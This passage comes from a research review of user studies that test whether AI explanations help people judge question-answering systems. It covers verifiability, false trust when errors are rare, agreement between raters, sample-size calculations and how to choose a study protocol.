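| González and colleagues | Evidence from Wikipedia, spoken or on screen | Do you accept the answer? | Usefulness | 50% | 15 cents gained or lost per accepted answer | 78% accuracy with a paragraph on screen, 68% with spoken confidence alone |
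| Pafla and colleagues (SQuAD) | Saliency maps and human highlights | Is the answer correct? | Usefulness | 50% | 50 pence for a perfect score | No significant effect on accuracy |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Cited source | Does the source support this? | Groundedness | 13% to 78% unsupported, by model | – | Pairs of raters agreed 88% to 92% of the time |
| Joshi and colleagues | Short rationale | What is the answer, before and after reading? | Usefulness | 33% to 43%, by model | – | 18% of rationales corrected a wrong answer |
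| Kim and colleagues | Paragraph, links or both | Which of two answers is right? | Usefulness | 50% | – | Only links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones |
| Palod and colleagues | Reasoning traces, one-sided and two-sided explanations | Is the answer correct? | Usefulness | 50% | 25 cents per correct judgement | 60% accuracy at best, 53% with the answer alone |

### How many papers test explanations on people

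Most papers on explainable AI include no test on people, but estimates of the share that do range from under 1% to about 20%.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest figure. Of the 18,254 papers on explainable AI it found in a large research database, 253 mentioned some kind of evaluation by people in the title or abstract, and 128 (0.7%) had carried one out. This is almost certainly an undercount, because the search terms included "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", the usual name for such a test. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies, almost five times as many.

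Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, had a language model read 617 papers on explainability from leading machine learning conferences between 2023 and 2025. About 11% claimed to include a user study, and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. About 20% of 108 papers from a 2025 conference on language processing claimed a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. That 12% error rate is large relative to the 11% of papers that claimed a user study, but the share was between 9% and 11% at all six machine learning conferences, which suggests that the model's answers were not simply random.

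Even a user study may provide little evidence. According to Pičulin and colleagues, most user studies have no baseline or no placebo explanations, which look like explanations but tell people nothing useful. Suh and colleagues found that in many evaluations, researchers only asked whether a method was explainable or compared it with an obviously flawed alternative.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Four had run a user study. Five showed explanation confirmation bias. They had assumed, without checking, that the explanations were correct because the explanations matched their expectations.

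### Ratings and performance

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used nearly the same explanations in two experiments to test whether ratings predict performance. In both, people saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI system judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients, and was wrong about six of the meals. For half of the meals, it showed four photographs of meals it considered similar as its explanation, and for the other half it listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

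The first experiment was a forward simulation task in which 183 participants saw the true fat content and predicted what the system would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, but 62% of them preferred the system that showed examples and 58% trusted it more.

In the second experiment, 102 people had to judge the fat content themselves. Eighteen had no help, 19 saw only the system's recommendation, and 65 also saw explanations, half of them examples and half ingredient lists. This time most people preferred the ingredient lists, but they caught more of the system's mistakes with the examples.

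| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| People right when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| People right when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| Leniency | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

Sensitivity and leniency follow from the first two rows. Leniency accounts for part of the difference on wrong recommendations, since people also accepted slightly more of the right recommendations with the ingredient lists. Each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, so the 15-point gap is based on 195 judgements for each kind. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

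They suggest that preferences reversed because forward simulation forces people to study the explanation, while people making their own decisions can ignore it. In a third study, 11 people made their own decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the examples, as people had in the forward simulation. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention, which may also be why people checked sources so often in the think-aloud sessions by Kim and colleagues. Studies that watch people closely may therefore overestimate how carefully people use explanations on their own.

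Ratings and performance sometimes agree. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered law school admission questions most accurately with explanations written by a language model, and rated those explanations most favourably. But researchers can't know whether the two agree in a new case without measuring performance.

Ratings are still the right measure of people's experience, such as whether an explanation is clear, how much effort it takes to read, or whether people would choose to use it. These things matter because an explanation can't help anyone who doesn't read it. Ratings can also reveal a problem that accuracy doesn't, such as people feeling equally well informed by explanations of right and wrong answers. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using ratings alongside measures of performance.

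### Does the explanation make the answer cheaper to check?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a general account of when explanations improve decisions. They are interested in *complementary performance*, where a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To do better than either alone, the person has to follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Someone who can't tell these cases apart can only trust it blindly or ignore it.
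2. Telling them apart requires checking the answer.
3. An explanation helps with this only if checking the answer with it takes less effort than solving the problem from scratch.
4. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which rarely settles whether the answer is right. A model can be wrong for a believable reason, or right for a bad one.
5. For many tasks, no explanation could make checking easy. Nobody can verify today whether a defendant will reoffend next year.

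They conclude that explanations will rarely produce complementary performance, and that for a single decision it matters little whether an explanation is faithful.

Their main example is a maze. If a system only reports that a path exists, people have to solve the maze to check. If it draws the path, they can trace it in seconds. The check works in only one direction, because a drawn path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution.

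If people can recognise every right answer from its explanation, and solve the problem themselves whenever the system is wrong, their accuracy is

accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

where a is the system's accuracy and h is the person's. In an example by Fok and Weld, a person who classifies images with 80% accuracy gets help from a system with an accuracy of only 10%. Together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. The formula assumes that people do as well on the questions the system gets wrong as on the others. When the same questions mislead both, the gain is smaller.

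Fok and Weld sort 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. They find complementary performance in all five cases where it did. Of the other 24, 21 show none, and in the remaining three people also achieved it with only the system's recommendation and confidence. Every result fits this division, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. One of the five successes, the spoken and visual study, had no group answering without the system, so it can't show that people did better with the system than alone.

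Several of the other experiments fit the argument. Wikipedia evidence, links to sources and verified quotations helped people by giving them something to check an answer against. Saliency maps, which marked words in a passage that people already had, made no clear difference. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people rely more on an AI system's predictions, largely on the wrong ones, and barely changed people's accuracy. Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants couldn't verify. If the argument is right, their explanations should have helped little, and the differences they found were small and uncertain.

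The results on law school questions are harder to reconcile with the rest. Fok and Weld classify written arguments about these questions as impossible to verify, based on the 2020 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. But in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, accuracy was 72.5% with a language model's explanations, 55.5% with expert explanations and 48.5% with the prediction alone. People also recovered from 47.5% of the system's mistakes with the model's explanations, more than with any other kind of help. The 24-point gap in accuracy between the model's explanations and the prediction alone is too large to dismiss, even though the published effect size implies only about 20 people per group.

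Fok and Weld describe verifiability as a matter of degree, so they could reasonably reply that a well-written argument makes it easier to check the logic. But if researchers decide what counts as verifiable after seeing the results, no result can contradict the theory. A fair test would first measure how long people need to check an answer correctly with and without each explanation, and then predict which explanations will help. Decision time alone isn't enough, because the coloured highlights that Nguyen and colleagues tested made people faster but not better at catching mistakes.

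Complementary performance is also a stricter standard than usefulness. Fok and Weld count the experiment with meals as a failure because people with explanations were right 74% of the time and the system alone 75%. But the explanations did help, since people who saw only the recommendation were right 68% of the time.

People don't always check answers that they can check, as the unopened links in the chatbot experiment show. The argument is therefore more convincing as an account of why explanations fail than as a prediction that verifiable ones will work.

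### When half of the answers are wrong

Five of the eight studies used sets of answers in which half were wrong. Palod and colleagues explain that with a nearly perfect system, people who accept every answer are usually right, so every explanation seems to work well. A balanced set also means each person has fewer answers to judge. If one answer in twenty were wrong, each person would have to judge 80 answers to see four wrong ones.

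This choice has a large effect on false trust, which depends on the acceptance rates H and F and on p, the share of the system's answers that are right:

false trust = (1 − p) × F ÷ [p × H + (1 − p) × F]

The table applies the acceptance rates for reasoning traces in the study by Palod and colleagues, 75% and 54%, to 2,000 answers.

| | Half wrong | One in twenty wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 750 of 1,000 | 1,425 of 1,900 |
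| Wrong answers accepted | 540 of 1,000 | 54 of 100 |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 42% | 3.7% |
| Rejected answers that are right | 35% | 91% |
| Accuracy | 60.5% | 73.6% |
| Accuracy if people accepted everything | 50% | 95% |

False trust drops from 42% to under 4%, although people are no better at noticing the system's mistakes. Their most common error is now rejecting a right answer.

Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes alone. If a person is right 60% of the time and a system 99.999% of the time, following the system is sensible even on the rare occasions when it is wrong. In an experiment where half of the answers are wrong, accepting everything is never sensible, so we can learn little from the results about how people should treat a reliable system.

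The calculation also assumes that people accept the same share of wrong answers however rare these are, but research on visual search suggests otherwise. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. The true drop in willingness may be smaller than the published one, since small studies tended to report the largest effects. If wrong answers work like these targets, people will accept answers more readily as a system improves, but will be no worse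 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Users of question answering systems rarely get such feedback, and in some classification tasks without it, people became more willing to report a rare category. But feedback isn't always necessary for the shift. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. The students knew how common these cells were but got no feedback during the main task. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones.

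Studies of automation give mixed results. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people monitored highly reliable systems less carefully. But in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people accepted correct advice more often from a more reliable system and rejected wrong advice about as often as they did with a less reliable one. None of these experiments involved question answering. Researchers could test the effect of reliability there by giving different groups the same kinds of explanations but different shares of wrong answers.

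### Agreement between raters

Raters agreed fairly closely about whether a source supports a text, less about whether supporting facts are helpful, and hardly at all about which of two good rationales is better. Raters who disagree about helpfulness may just have different needs, but when they disagree about whether a source supports a claim, some of them are probably wrong.

A plain percentage can make agreement look better than it is. If two raters each mark 95% of sentences as supported at random, without reading them, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the sentences. Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa correct for this chance agreement.

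Adding raters doesn't remove a bias they share. If each of three raters is independently right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p² × (1 − p)

If three raters each have a 60% chance of judging an answer correctly, and they judge independently, their majority is right 65% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Epping and colleagues observed this drop in reliability with the rare cancerous cells, where a majority of seven students missed even more than the average student. A majority vote on a system's answers would catch more of the easy mistakes and fewer of the hard ones than one rater would.

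### How many judgements a study needs

Suppose that people accept 50% of wrong answers without an explanation, and that an explanation lowers this to 45%. To have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

judgements of wrong answers. If half of the answers are wrong, this means 3,120 judgements per group. If one in twenty is wrong, it means 31,200.

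The next table shows the same calculation for the studies that used error detection or a similar task. It gives the smallest difference in wrong acceptance rates that each study had an 80% chance of finding, if all judgements were independent and people accepted about half of the wrong answers.

| Study | Judgements of wrong answers per condition | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lamm and colleagues | About 2,350 | 4 points |
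| González and colleagues | 1,350 | 5 points |
| Kim and colleagues | 308 | 11 points |
| Palod and colleagues | 96 to 100 | 20 points |
| Pafla and colleagues | 60 to 64 | 25 points |

Most effects of explanations in these studies are smaller than 10 points, so the last three could easily have missed a typical one.

In practice, judgements by the same person are correlated. If each person judges m wrong answers and the correlation between these judgements is r, the number of judgements needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 20 wrong answers per person and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 4,500 judgements from 226 people. With four wrong answers per person, each group needs only about 2,000 judgements, but from about 507 people.

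Questions differ too, and if a type of explanation happens to work unusually well on a few questions, recruiting more people doesn't help. Mixed models like the one in the QED study don't always account for this. The one Palod and colleagues used assumes that each type of explanation has the same effect on every problem. If the effect varies, their results are less certain than the model suggests, and only a study with more problems could reduce that uncertainty.

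Researchers can use fewer participants if they show each person several kinds of explanation, because each person serves as their own comparison and differences between people largely cancel out. But people may carry a habit from one explanation to the next or guess what the researchers hope to find. Buçinca and colleagues varied the order of the explanations to balance such effects, but Shekarpour and colleagues did not.

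Seeing explanations side by side may also change how people rate them. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw explanations in isolation trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as responses with genuine ones. In a direct comparison, people might notice differences that they would miss in ordinary use, where they usually see only one explanation.

### Choosing a protocol

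A study that tests whether explanations are useful needs a comparison group that sees the answer without the explanation, preferably with a calibrated confidence score. It should report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Otherwise, the best protocol depends on the research question.

| Research question | Protocol | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Do people find the explanation clear and want to use it? | Ratings by the intended readers | People favour fluent explanations that match their expectations |
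| Does the source support the answer? | Trained raters compare each claim with its source, without seeing a model's verdict | Raters fill gaps from their own knowledge |
| Does the explanation help people catch wrong answers? | Error detection | An unrealistic share of wrong answers changes how willing people are to accept |
| Does it help people answer questions themselves? | People answer before and after reading, and a control group answers twice without it | The explanation may give away the answer |
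| Can people predict what the system will do? | Forward simulation on new questions | People have to study explanations that they might otherwise ignore |
| Does the explanation reflect how the model reached its answer? | Changes to the model or its input, with no raters | Altered inputs may not resemble ordinary ones |
| Does it improve decisions in real use? | A randomised trial with real users and the system's natural mistakes | Wrong answers are rare, so a small trial will miss most effects |
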